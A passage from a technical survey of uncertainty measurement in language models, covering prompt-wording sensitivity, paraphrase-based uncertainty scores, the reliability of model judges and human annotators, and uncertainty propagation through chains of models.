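On GPQA, nearly half of the questions went from right to wrong or back when only the template changed. Even these figures can hide changes, because a model that gives a different wrong answer each time still gets the same verdict. The rankings on GPQA also remained unstable, with a correlation of only 0.50 among the four open models under the judge. Greedy decoding may account for some of the changes, since a slight shift in probabilities can tip a close choice. (A judge can have a sensitivity to wording of its own, as *JudgeSense* points out in reply to Hua and colleagues.)

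Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, looked at individual answers. They tested models from four families at temperature 0, converted the answers to standard option labels, and computed the share of prompt versions that gave the most common answer:

| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
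| Labels of the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Layout and spacing | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Paraphrase of the instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Rewording mattered much less than how the options were presented, but the figures for option order may overstate its effect. After shuffling the options, an analyst has to convert each letter back to the option it stood for. Otherwise, a model that always picks the same option will look inconsistent. Kamal and colleagues describe this conversion for new labels, but for shuffled options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer, which opinion questions don't have.

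*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) concludes instead that types of change are largely interchangeable sources of noise. It measures task performance, where changes in individual answers can cancel out. The types in the table also differ much less when option order is excluded. An analyst should still report each type separately, since averaging a strong effect of order with several weak effects of wording would hide the strong one.

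### Four ways to turn rewrites into a score

Variation across paraphrases can also signal errors. If the correct answer is the same for every wording and a model's answers differ in meaning, at least one of them must be wrong. Four recent methods rely on rewriting the question, but they don't all measure prompt uncertainty. They come from *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025), *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025), *Semantic Volume* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), whose method is called Spectral Uncertainty.

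| Method | How it rewrites the question | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Same meaning | Answers |
| Inv-Entropy (Song and colleagues) | Same or similar meaning | Questions and answers |
| Semantic Volume (Li and colleagues) | Free rewriting | The rewritten questions |
| Spectral Uncertainty (Walha and colleagues) | One possible reading each | Answers |

### Spreading the samples over paraphrases

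Cox and colleagues asked how best to divide a fixed number of answers among paraphrases. They represent each answer as a point in space, using the coordinates from Lin and colleagues' graph of answers. The score is the total variance of these points, which splits in the same way as entropy:

total variance = average variance within paraphrases + variance between the paraphrases' averages

The share of uncertainty due to wording depends on the measure. In the example with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, wording accounts for 49% of the variance but 40% of the entropy.

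They tested GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For GPT-3.5, these are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers with twelve answers per question:

| Paraphrases × answers to each | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 12 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 × 6 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3 × 4 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 3 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 6 × 2 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

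Spreading the samples across paraphrases helped on both datasets. On TriviaQA, one answer to each of six paraphrases (0.85) did slightly better than twelve answers to a single paraphrase. Semantic entropy also improved, from 0.80 to 0.83 with four paraphrases, so the benefit isn't specific to variance. Raising the temperature also improved error detection but, unlike paraphrasing, made the answers less accurate.

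Cox and colleagues also divide the variance between paraphrases by the total variance to get a sensitivity ratio. Chance alone keeps this ratio above zero, so they use a baseline of 1/n, where n is the number of answers per paraphrase. On TriviaQA, with two paraphrases and six answers to each, the baseline is 17%. Llama 2's base version scored 34% and its chat version 38%. They conclude that training a model for conversation makes it more sensitive to wording.

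This comparison is weakened by the formula, which adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A question with twelve identical answers therefore gets a ratio of exactly 50%, and this alone will raise the average ratio of a chat model that repeats itself more often. With six paraphrases and two answers to each, where the baseline is also 50%, the two versions' ratios were almost equal, at 53% and 54%.

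The AUROCs are better evidence. On TriviaQA, using six paraphrases instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84 for the chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version.

### Working back from answers to questions

Most scores measure how much the answers vary for a given question. Inv-Entropy measures how many questions could have led to a given answer. Song and colleagues use the original question and nine paraphrases, and proceed as follows:

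1. Sample several answers to each of the ten questions, then draw one answer per question at random.
2. Compute the similarity between every pair of questions, and divide each row of the resulting matrix by its sum. Call this matrix P_x.
3. Do the same for the ten answers to get P_y.
4. Multiply the matrices to get Q = P_y P_x, and compute −Σ_i Q_ii ln Q_ii from the diagonal entries.
5. Repeat with new random draws of answers and average the results.

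The entry Q_ji is the probability that a two-step walk starting at answer j ends at question i. The first step goes from answer j to a similar answer, and the second goes from that answer's question to a similar question. Each diagonal entry is the probability that the walk ends at the question its starting answer belongs to.

The score needs imperfect paraphrases. If every pair of questions had similarity 1, every entry of Q would be 0.1 and the score would be ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the answers were. New calculations for less similar questions show the range widening:

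| Similarity between questions | All ten answers the same | All ten answers unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.43 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 3.10 |

This may explain why Song and colleagues got better results from their own rewriting program, GAAP. It replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes some words, and recombines pieces of the resulting sentences. These edits can easily change the meaning of the prompt, so a high score may partly reflect changes in meaning as well as wording.

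With ordinary paraphrases and GPT-3.5, Inv-Entropy had the highest AUROC on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Inv-Entropy | Best existing measure |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MMLU | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.04 to 0.06, so only the lead on MMLU is clear. A version that worked forwards, from questions to answers, did just as well on TriviaQA but 0.05 to 0.07 worse on SciQ, MMLU and GSM8K, so working backwards seems to help on some tasks.

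Song and colleagues also propose a test that counts how often a score rises when the temperature rises, which requires no answer key. Inv-Entropy does well on this test. But the Scotland example showed that the correct entropy over meanings can fall as temperature rises, so the test can penalise an accurate score.

### Measuring the volume of the rewrites

To detect ambiguous questions, Li and colleagues have Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each question 20 times and turn each rewrite into an embedding of length 1. If the rewrites mean much the same, their embeddings point in similar directions and enclose little volume. With the embeddings as the columns of a matrix V, the score is

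ln det(VᵀV + εI)

where det is the determinant, here the squared volume, I is the identity matrix, and ε is 10⁻¹⁰, which keeps the logarithm finite. Before this step, they reduce the embeddings to ten dimensions.

Like Guo and colleagues' surface-form score, this one ignores the model's answers, so it doesn't measure prompt uncertainty.

It is a weak detector of ambiguity. On a set of questions from the CLAMBER benchmark, half of them ambiguous, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 57% for the best prompt that asked ChatGPT directly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for calling every question ambiguous.

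Li and colleagues also apply the formula to 20 sampled answers to one prompt, which measures output uncertainty. For Llama 3.2 1B on TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for semantic entropy. The formula treats exact repeats very differently from rewordings, however. With the similarities from the earlier encoder example, and leaving out the reduction in dimensions, pairs of answers score as follows:

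| Two answers | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Edinburgh" twice | 1 | −22.3 |
| Two wordings of Edinburgh | 0.97 | −2.8 |
| Edinburgh and Glasgow | 0.91 | −1.8 |

A new wording raises the score by about 20, and a new city raises it by only one more than that. For short answers, the score is therefore close to a count of distinct strings.

### Clarifying the question instead of paraphrasing it

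Walha and colleagues start from ambiguous questions such as "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. GPT-4o writes up to ten clarified versions of each question, each with a single meaning, and the model under test answers each version ten times. Walha and colleagues then compute the von Neumann entropy of the embedded answers and split it into the average entropy within each version and a part due to differences between versions.

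They prove that this split works for any concave measure, meaning one for which the part between prompts is never negative. Shannon entropy and von Neumann entropy with a fixed kernel are both concave, but similarity-sensitive entropy isn't, as the earlier figure of −0.14 showed. For the three paraphrases above, if answers A and B have similarity 0.3, the total von Neumann entropy is 0.594, with 0.357 within prompts and 0.237 between them.

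The mathematics is the same as for paraphrases, but the interpretation is different. If the model always names one team for the first reading and one player for the second, all the entropy lies between the prompts. This entropy comes from ambiguity in the input and isn't evidence of a fault in the model. Walha and colleagues therefore call the between-prompt part of the entropy aleatoric, while Cox and colleagues call it epistemic. Each label makes sense for the kind of rewrite it was applied to, but a reader who sees only the label can't tell which kind produced the number.

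The closest competitor uses the same clarifications but groups the answers and computes ordinary entropy. These are the AUROCs of the two methods:

| Task | Model | Spectral Uncertainty | Ordinary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Finding ambiguous instructions (AmbigInst) | Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.86 | 0.70 |
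| Finding wrong answers (TriviaQA) | Phi-4 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Finding wrong answers (Natural Questions) | Phi-4 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Graded similarity helped a lot on ambiguous instructions and little or not at all on the other tasks. Semantic entropy from a single prompt reached only 0.85 and 0.72 on TriviaQA, but it used only ten answers instead of up to 100. GPT-4o's clarifications may also have given the tested models useful information.

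### When a rewrite adds or removes information

In *Prompting the Unknown*, Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2026) study how the amount of relevant information in a prompt affects the answers. They attribute the entropy of the answers to four sources: missing details in the prompt, the quality of the model, tasks with no single outcome (such as a coin toss), and different wordings of the same answer. They prove that, for an idealised model, adding relevant information to the prompt lowers the entropy.

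This can hold only on average over the possible added information. A new symptom can make two diagnoses equally likely when one of them previously had probability 0.9, which raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues took 100 multiple-choice medical questions and removed more and more of the background text. They sampled 100 answers to each version at temperature 1. As the text shrank, accuracy fell and entropy rose for every model. Gemma 2 27B with the full text did better than GPT-4o-mini with up to 80% of it. Adding irrelevant text could also raise the entropy.

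Removing a symptom changes the question, so this experiment doesn't measure prompt uncertainty. A careless paraphrase can also change the question, for example by replacing "a 70-year-old smoker" with "a patient". The split would then count the effect of the lost detail as an effect of the wording. An unusually high entropy within one paraphrase is a reason to reread it. In the example with three paraphrases, the third has an entropy of 0.500, compared with 0.325 for the others, so an analyst should check it for a missing detail before attributing the higher entropy to the model.

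## Measuring uncertainty in how the answer is interpreted

In the last of the three stages, a person or a second language model acting as a judge interprets the output Y. The interpretation, Z, is a short verdict in most studies.

To measure uncertainty at this stage, an analyst keeps the prompt and the output fixed and collects several verdicts on the same text. What the disagreement means depends on what changes between verdicts:

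| What changes | What disagreement can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Chance in the judge's own sampling |
| The wording of the judge's instructions | Sensitivity to wording |
| The order of two answers under comparison | A preference for the first or second position |
| The judge | Different knowledge, standards or tastes |

Chance also contributes to the disagreement in the last three rows. As with prompt uncertainty, the analyst has to measure that contribution with plain repeats and subtract it.

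### How a judge can shrink or create uncertainty

In the running example, the model answers "Edinburgh" with probability 0.6 and "Glasgow" with probability 0.4. A lenient judge accepts the first answer 95% of the time and the second 90% of the time. The chance that it accepts an answer is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.93

The entropy of the verdict is 0.25 nats, compared with 0.67 for the answers. The verdict can also have higher entropy than the answers. If a model always gives the same answer and the judge accepts it half the time, the answers have an entropy of zero and the verdicts have 0.69.

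A judge can create uncertainty only if its verdict on a fixed text varies. A judge that always treats the same text in the same way can only merge answers, as a looser matching rule does. The split used earlier for prompts also works here:

H(Z) = H(Z | Y) + I(Z; Y)

The first term is the average entropy of the verdicts when the answer is held fixed, and the second is the part that comes from differences between the answers. For the lenient judge, the terms are 0.249 and 0.005. Its verdicts have low entropy because it accepts almost everything, and they depend very little on which city the model named.

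A stricter judge that accepts "Edinburgh" 95% of the time and "Glasgow" 10% of the time has a verdict entropy of 0.67, of which 0.42 comes from the answers. This judge is much better even though its verdicts are more uncertain, so low verdict entropy doesn't show that a judge is good.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same arithmetic to estimate a model's accuracy from a judge's verdicts. If θ is the true accuracy, q₁ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, the judge accepts

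p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ means dividing by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0.05 for the lenient judge and 0.85 for the stricter one. With the lenient judge, an increase in the acceptance rate from 0.93 to 0.94 would raise the estimated accuracy from 60% to 80%.

J also depends on which model wrote the answers. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Fiedler estimated that Gemma 4 31B, as the judge, had a J of 0.18 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. A judge's J on one model's answers is therefore weak evidence of its J on another's.

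### Repeating the verdict and changing the judge

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions. Each model made every comparison 50 times at temperature 1. A single verdict matched the same model's majority verdict about 86% of the time. The two models' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions (76%).

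The 86% is how often a single call agrees with a majority, while the 76% is how often two majorities agree, and majorities average out most of the chance variation. Two single calls to the same judge agree less than 86% of the time. If 14% of verdicts on a question differ from the majority and only two verdicts are possible, two calls disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24%, of the time.

The share of verdicts that differed from the majority also varied between questions, at 3% across 14 of them and 24% across the other 15. Verdicts on factual questions were mostly stable, and most of the disagreement came from coding, writing and reasoning. Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so judges would probably be more consistent on ordinary pairs of answers. The order of the two answers also varied at random between calls, so the 14% average includes any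 effect of position as well as chance.

Setting the temperature to zero cut the share of minority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Majority voting also helps. On average, 11 calls were enough to match the 50-call majority 95% of the time, while the less stable questions needed 15 calls to reach 90%. Voting reduces random variation but doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias, which recurs in every call.

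Scoring one answer at a time isn't necessarily more consistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response at temperature 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Judges do much better on narrow tasks. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), a judge at temperature zero only checked whether each answer matched the answer key, and a manual check of 100 outputs found one verdict that differed from a person's.

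### Rewording the judge's instructions

Yagubyan also tried a second version of the instructions on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, but when 20 votes are split almost evenly, the majority can change by chance.

The revised version of *JudgeSense* is better evidence, because it subtracts the judge's disagreement with itself. It covers 25 judges and 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions, such as one asking whether a statement is "factually correct" and one asking whether it is "accurate". If a judge gives verdict k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other, rewording lowers the expected agreement by

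½ Σ_k (p_k − q_k)²

Squaring makes small shifts almost disappear. A judge that accepts an answer 95% of the time under one wording and 85% under the other loses only 0.01. The average losses were:

| Task | Possible verdicts | Loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 0.181 |
| Checking a fact | Yes or no | 0.057 |
| Choosing the better response | A or B | 0.045 |
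| Choosing the more relevant passage | A or B | 0.034 |

Models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, so 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 independent judges would. After allowing for this, only the first two losses were clearly above 0.02, the threshold for a meaningful effect.

Much of the loss on coherence comes from the scale. Reducing the five ratings to high and low cut the loss from 0.181 to 0.074. Most of the ratings that changed had moved by a single point. Someone who needs only a pass or a fail should therefore ask for that instead of a rating.

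The software that runs a judge also affects its reliability. On coherence, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself 99.8% of the time when called directly, but only 68.4% of the time inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. Its agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The measured effect of wording, which is self-agreement minus agreement across wordings, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less reliable. A report should therefore give both agreement rates, measured in the software where the judge will run.

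### When there is no single correct verdict

Disagreement between judges is harder to interpret when a text has more than one correct reading. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, collected to see how often people agree. For most items, annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither.

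Annotators read a sentence describing a person at sunrise "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and judged whether it follows that the person is falling to safety. Fifty said yes and fifty chose "neither", an entropy of 0.69 nats. Both readings are reasonable, since a parachute suggests a safe landing but the sentence doesn't mention one.

In another item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". The extra labels showed that the original majority was misleading, whereas for the parachute item they only confirmed that people disagree.

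The majority label changed for 25% of the items from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI, two standard datasets. Nie and colleagues had selected items on which only three of the original five annotators agreed, so the share in the full datasets would be much lower. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because annotators had to pass a test and faced regular checks on items with an undisputed answer.

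These items require the same kind of judgment as the entailment test that semantic entropy uses to group answers. When people are split on whether one text follows from another, there may be no correct grouping for a classifier to find.

Forcing each annotator to choose one label also hides information. Suppose half of the annotators choose "yes" and half choose "no". Each half might think the other is wrong, or all of them might find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proposes letting annotators select every option they find reasonable, which would distinguish these cases.

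A consistent model judge can hide disagreement in a similar way. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a US judge, Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". A court would normally compare several definitions and justify its choice, but a model may return only one. If it returns the same one every time, the measured entropy is zero even though the word's meaning is still contested.

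Letting judges answer "conflicting" doesn't fully solve this. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four judges 150 claims that the AVeriTeC fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. The instructions described that verdict in detail and told the judges not to reduce mixed evidence to one side, but they still chose "supports" or "refutes" for 21% to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked separately whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the judges recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. The exact rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has independently checked how reliable the "conflicting" label is.

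### Separating a judge's ignorance from disagreement among people

If people are split on an item, the best a judge can do is predict the split. It might predict 50% "yes" because it has learned that people disagree, or because it has no information about what they think. The two predictions have the same entropy, but collecting human labels would help only in the second case.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates these cases by treating the judge's prediction as if it were worth a certain number of human labels. Let q be the share of "yes" labels that the judge predicts, λ the number of labels its prediction is worth, and c the number of "yes" labels among n already collected. The updated prediction is

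m = (λq + c) / (λ + n)

A statistical model estimates λ from existing labels. The entropy of the updated prediction then splits into two parts:

H(m) = expected disagreement among people + the judge's remaining ignorance

The second part is the mutual information between the next label and the unknown split. Suppose a judge predicts an even split for the parachute item, and its prediction carries as much weight as five labels. The total entropy is 0.693, made up of 0.603 for disagreement and 0.090 for ignorance. After 100 human labels that split evenly, the total is still 0.693, but ignorance has fallen to 0.005. An analyst who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the labels had provided no information.

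Lail tested the method against a known truth by giving GPT-5.6 Terra written descriptions of 500 loaded three-sided dice and having it predict their rolls. A die's true randomness stood in for disagreement among people. The ignorance score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judge's error and only 0.08 with the die's randomness. The disagreement score correlated at 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error.

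The judge's stated confidence was useless. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was so informative that the judge's predictions were almost perfect.

On 3,113 ChaosNLI items, Lail then compared rules for choosing which tenth to send to people for labelling. Choosing by ignorance removed 15.0 units of prediction error, compared with 8.2 for choosing by total entropy. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed about as much, 14.3. The judge's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every item, so the ignorance score mostly reflected how many labels an item already had. The results are good evidence against choosing by total entropy, but they don't yet show that the more elaborate ignorance score is worth using.

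### Can agreement between judges be trusted?

A common way to reduce the effect of one judge's quirks is to use a panel of several. But the judges may share training data and preferences, which can lead them to agree for the same wrong reason. *JudgeSense* cites an estimate that nine frontier judges from seven model families provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how risky a panel's verdict is on each item, without using any correct answers. They start from the probability that judge j prefers the first of two answers to item i under condition c, such as a reversed order or stricter instructions. Its log-odds are

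a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + error

Here q_i is the panel's shared preference on the item, a_j is how strongly the judge follows it, and b_j is the judge's general leaning towards the first answer. The effect of the condition on all judges is δ_c, and κ_jc is any extra effect on this judge. The fitted model supplies three warning signs:

1. The panel's average preference is close to even, which gives it a high entropy.
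2. A judge's probabilities are uncertain or differ from what the other judges' responses predict.
3. The changed conditions have a large effect on the predicted preference.

Ba and colleagues convert each sign to a percentile z between 0 and 1 and combine them as

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

Percentiles of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 give a risk of 0.62, well above their average of 0.47, so one high percentile still raises the risk substantially when the other two are low.

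| Benchmark | Panel's error rate | Error rate in the safest half | AUROC | Best simpler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| HaluEval | 19% | 8% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MMLU | 23% | 6% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| LLMBar | 37% | 24% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| LLMEval² | 21% | 16% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Sorting verdicts by risk is clearly useful, especially on MMLU, where the lowest-risk half of verdicts had about a quarter of the overall error rate. Its advantage over simpler scores is small, and each LLMEval² test used only 40 items.

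"Error" may also be the wrong word on Chatbot Arena, where the reference is human preference. Yagubyan cites a 66% human agreement rate there, so much of the panel's 34% error rate may be disagreement between people.

### Letting the judge abstain

A judge can abstain when a verdict looks risky. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adds a web search before that step. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is correct. If its uncertainty is above a threshold, it searches the web and decides again. If its uncertainty is then above a second threshold, it abstains and flags the case for a person.

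Badshah and colleagues choose the thresholds using a set of cases with known answers. For each pair of thresholds, they count how many verdicts the judge would have given and how many would have been wrong. They then use the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact calculation based on the binomial distribution, to find an upper limit on the true error rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10% takes 29 verdicts if none is wrong and 46 if one is. Among the pairs that meet the target, they choose the one that lets the judge give the most verdicts.

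They tested this on four sets of factual questions, using judge models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The method kept to its target error rate and gave considerably more verdicts than either memory or search alone. On TriviaQA, with a target error rate of 20%, Qwen3-14B could settle about 45% of cases without searching.

The guarantee holds for thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many pairs on the same cases weakens it, so Badshah and colleagues also report a stricter version that corrects for the search. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones and that each question has one correct verdict. It counts errors against reference labels that come from string matching or another model, so mistakes in those labels carry over. For an item like the parachute, no threshold can make "yes" or "no" correct, so it would be better to report the split.

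### How people read an answer and its stated confidence

Human readers are harder to measure than model judges because asking someone to judge the same answer again mostly tests whether they remember their first verdict. Analysts therefore usually collect one verdict from each of many people. Lail points out that one verdict per person on each item isn't enough to separate lasting differences between people from each person's own inconsistency.

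Stated confidence can also change a reader's verdict without changing the answer. Suppose an experiment shows each reader either "Edinburgh" or "Edinburgh, and I am 90% sure", and 70% accept the first version while 90% accept the second. The entropy of the verdicts falls from 0.61 to 0.33, although the model is no more certain.

That helps only if the stated confidence is justified. In Lail's dice experiment, someone who took the judge's confidence at face value would have trusted it most when it had no information to go on. But that experiment tested a model, not its readers. The judge studies don't show whether people reduce a model's uncertainty, amplify it or leave it unchanged, which is the question Herbold and Lemmerich ask.

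### Passing answers from one model to the next

In a chain of models, a second model interprets the first model's answer, and that interpretation becomes the input to a further step. Suppose the first model names Scotland's capital and the second names the main railway station in that city. If the second model receives "Glasgow", it may answer "Glasgow Central" every time. Repeating only the second step gives an entropy of zero, while repeating the whole chain gives 0.67. The analyst therefore has to restart from the first prompt for each repetition.

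A later step can also correct an earlier step's error. If the second model checks the city and changes "Glasgow" to "Edinburgh" three times out of four, the probability of Edinburgh rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.33.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough to know how reliable the whole chain is. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, steps with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. Suppose a task has ten such steps and all must be right. If the errors are independent, the task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If they always occur together, it succeeds 90% of the time, and if no two ever occur together, it never succeeds.

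In tests with four models and up to 50 steps, Lin, Lan and colleagues found that errors at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four existing methods for tracking uncertainty along a chain, which differ in what they pass on. SAUP adds up the uncertainty of the steps, giving more weight to those where the reasoning has drifted. TRACER emphasises the riskiest episodes, which an average would dilute. UProp samples alternative decisions to separate a step's own uncertainty from what it inherited from earlier steps. AUQ stores the agent's confidence and explanations in memory and has the agent reconsider before it acts.

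A single score can warn the next model that an answer is doubtful, but it doesn't contain the alternatives. LProp passes on a list of candidate answers with their weights, along with some of the first model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, it updates the weight of candidate i to a value proportional to

[(1 − α) × inherited weight + α × weight from the new evidence] × e^(ρ_i)

where α sets how much the new evidence counts and ρ_i is a learned correction for that candidate. Suppose α is 0.5, the corrections are zero and the new evidence gives Edinburgh 0.9. If the first model passed on both cities with weights 0.6 and 0.4, Edinburgh rises to 0.75. If it had passed on only a sampled answer of "Glasgow", Edinburgh would reach just 0.45 and the mistake would survive.

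Shi and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B on four sets of questions. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, it scored 0.80 with Qwen, compared with 0.70 for the best of the other four methods. It also gave better answers and used the fewest tokens. However, they tested it only on question-answering tasks rearranged into a handoff between two models, not on long tasks with real tools. The method also needs labelled training data and access to a model's internal state, which rules out most closed models.

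### Does this stage still lack a formal treatment?

Several papers now measure uncertainty in the verdicts of model judges. Lail splits the entropy of a judge's prediction into two parts with different remedies, Ba and colleagues model the probabilities of a panel of judges, and Badshah and colleagues bound the error rate on the cases where a judge doesn't abstain. In March 2026, Herbold and Lemmerich called the interpretation stage the obvious gap in the literature because researchers rarely considered the probabilities and entropy of judgements. That was a little too strong even then, since ChaosNLI had reported the entropy of human verdicts in 2020, and it is now out of date for model judges.

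These studies all start from a fixed output, though, so they don't show how much of the uncertainty in a verdict came from earlier stages. Herbold and Lemmerich also call for an analysis of the whole tree, and the entropy split extends to all three stages:

H(Z) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X) + H(Z | X, Y)

The terms are the parts due to the wording of the prompt, the sampling of the output and the judge. In the small tree from earlier, where two wordings of the question about Scotland lead to a "correct" verdict 77% of the time, they are:

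| Source | Entropy of the verdict | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | 0.194 | 36% |
| Sampling of the output | 0.270 | 50% |
| The judge | 0.075 | 14% |
| Total | 0.539 | 100% |

Replacing this judge with a perfectly consistent one would remove its 0.075 from the total but could also change the other parts. A judge that accepted every wording of "Edinburgh" and always rejected "Glasgow" would raise the share of "correct" verdicts to 80% and lower the total entropy only to 0.500. The part due to sampling would rise from 0.270 to 0.337, because the verdict would then depend entirely on the output.

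## Matching the measure to the task

Most of the measures described so far can run on any kind of text, so an analyst has to choose one that suits the task. Herbold and Lemmerich recommend hard clustering for tasks with clear, well-separated categories, such as multiple-choice questions, and soft clustering for tasks that have no clear right answer and where quality is a matter of degree, such as essays and summaries.

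They infer the rule from the form of the measures, and their paper contains no experiments. Many tasks also fall between the cases the rule covers. A list of oceans with one missing is partly right, although its items are clearly separate. A program either works or doesn't, but it can be very hard to tell whether two programs belong in the same group.

### Choosing a distance

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, start from the cost of a mistake instead. Their method has four steps:

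1. Sample several outputs and convert each one into the structure that the task needs, such as a label or a set.
2. Choose a distance d(a, b) that reflects how bad it would be to answer a when b is right.
3. Find the answer with the lowest average distance to the samples.
4. Report that lowest average distance as the uncertainty.

If p(b) is the share of samples with structure b, the uncertainty is

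R = min_a Σ_b p(b) d(a, b)

Decision theorists call this the minimum Bayes risk. For several structures, a formula gives both the best answer and the risk:

| Structure | Distance | Best answer | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0 if equal, otherwise 1 | Most common label | 1 − max p |
| Sets | Number of items in only one of the sets | Items in at least half of the samples | Σ min(p_i, 1 − p_i) |
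| Knowledge graphs | Number of relations in only one of the graphs | Relations in at least half of the samples | Σ min(p_i, 1 − p_i) |
| Embeddings of length 1 | 1 − cosine similarity | Direction of the mean μ | 1 − ‖μ‖ |
| Probability vectors | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Mean vector | H(mean) − mean of H |

For labels, the risk is the share of samples that disagree with the majority. If six of ten samples name Edinburgh and four name Glasgow, the risk is 0.4. Risk can rank questions differently from entropy. A question with two equally common answers has a risk of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. A question with one answer at probability 0.6 and four others at 0.1 each has a lower risk, 0.4, but a higher entropy, 1.23.

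A knowledge graph stores a text as a set of relations between things, so the formula for sets applies. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which is the capital of France" contains two relations, one between the tower and Paris and one between Paris and France.

For embeddings, the risk is 1 minus the length of the average vector, which shrinks as the samples' directions spread out. If the two cities have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the length is 0.81 and the risk is 0.19. The squared length equals the average similarity over all pairs of samples, so the risk equals 1 − √(1 − Deg). It therefore ranks prompts in the same order as Deg computed from the same cosines, though Tomov and colleagues did not include Deg in their comparison.

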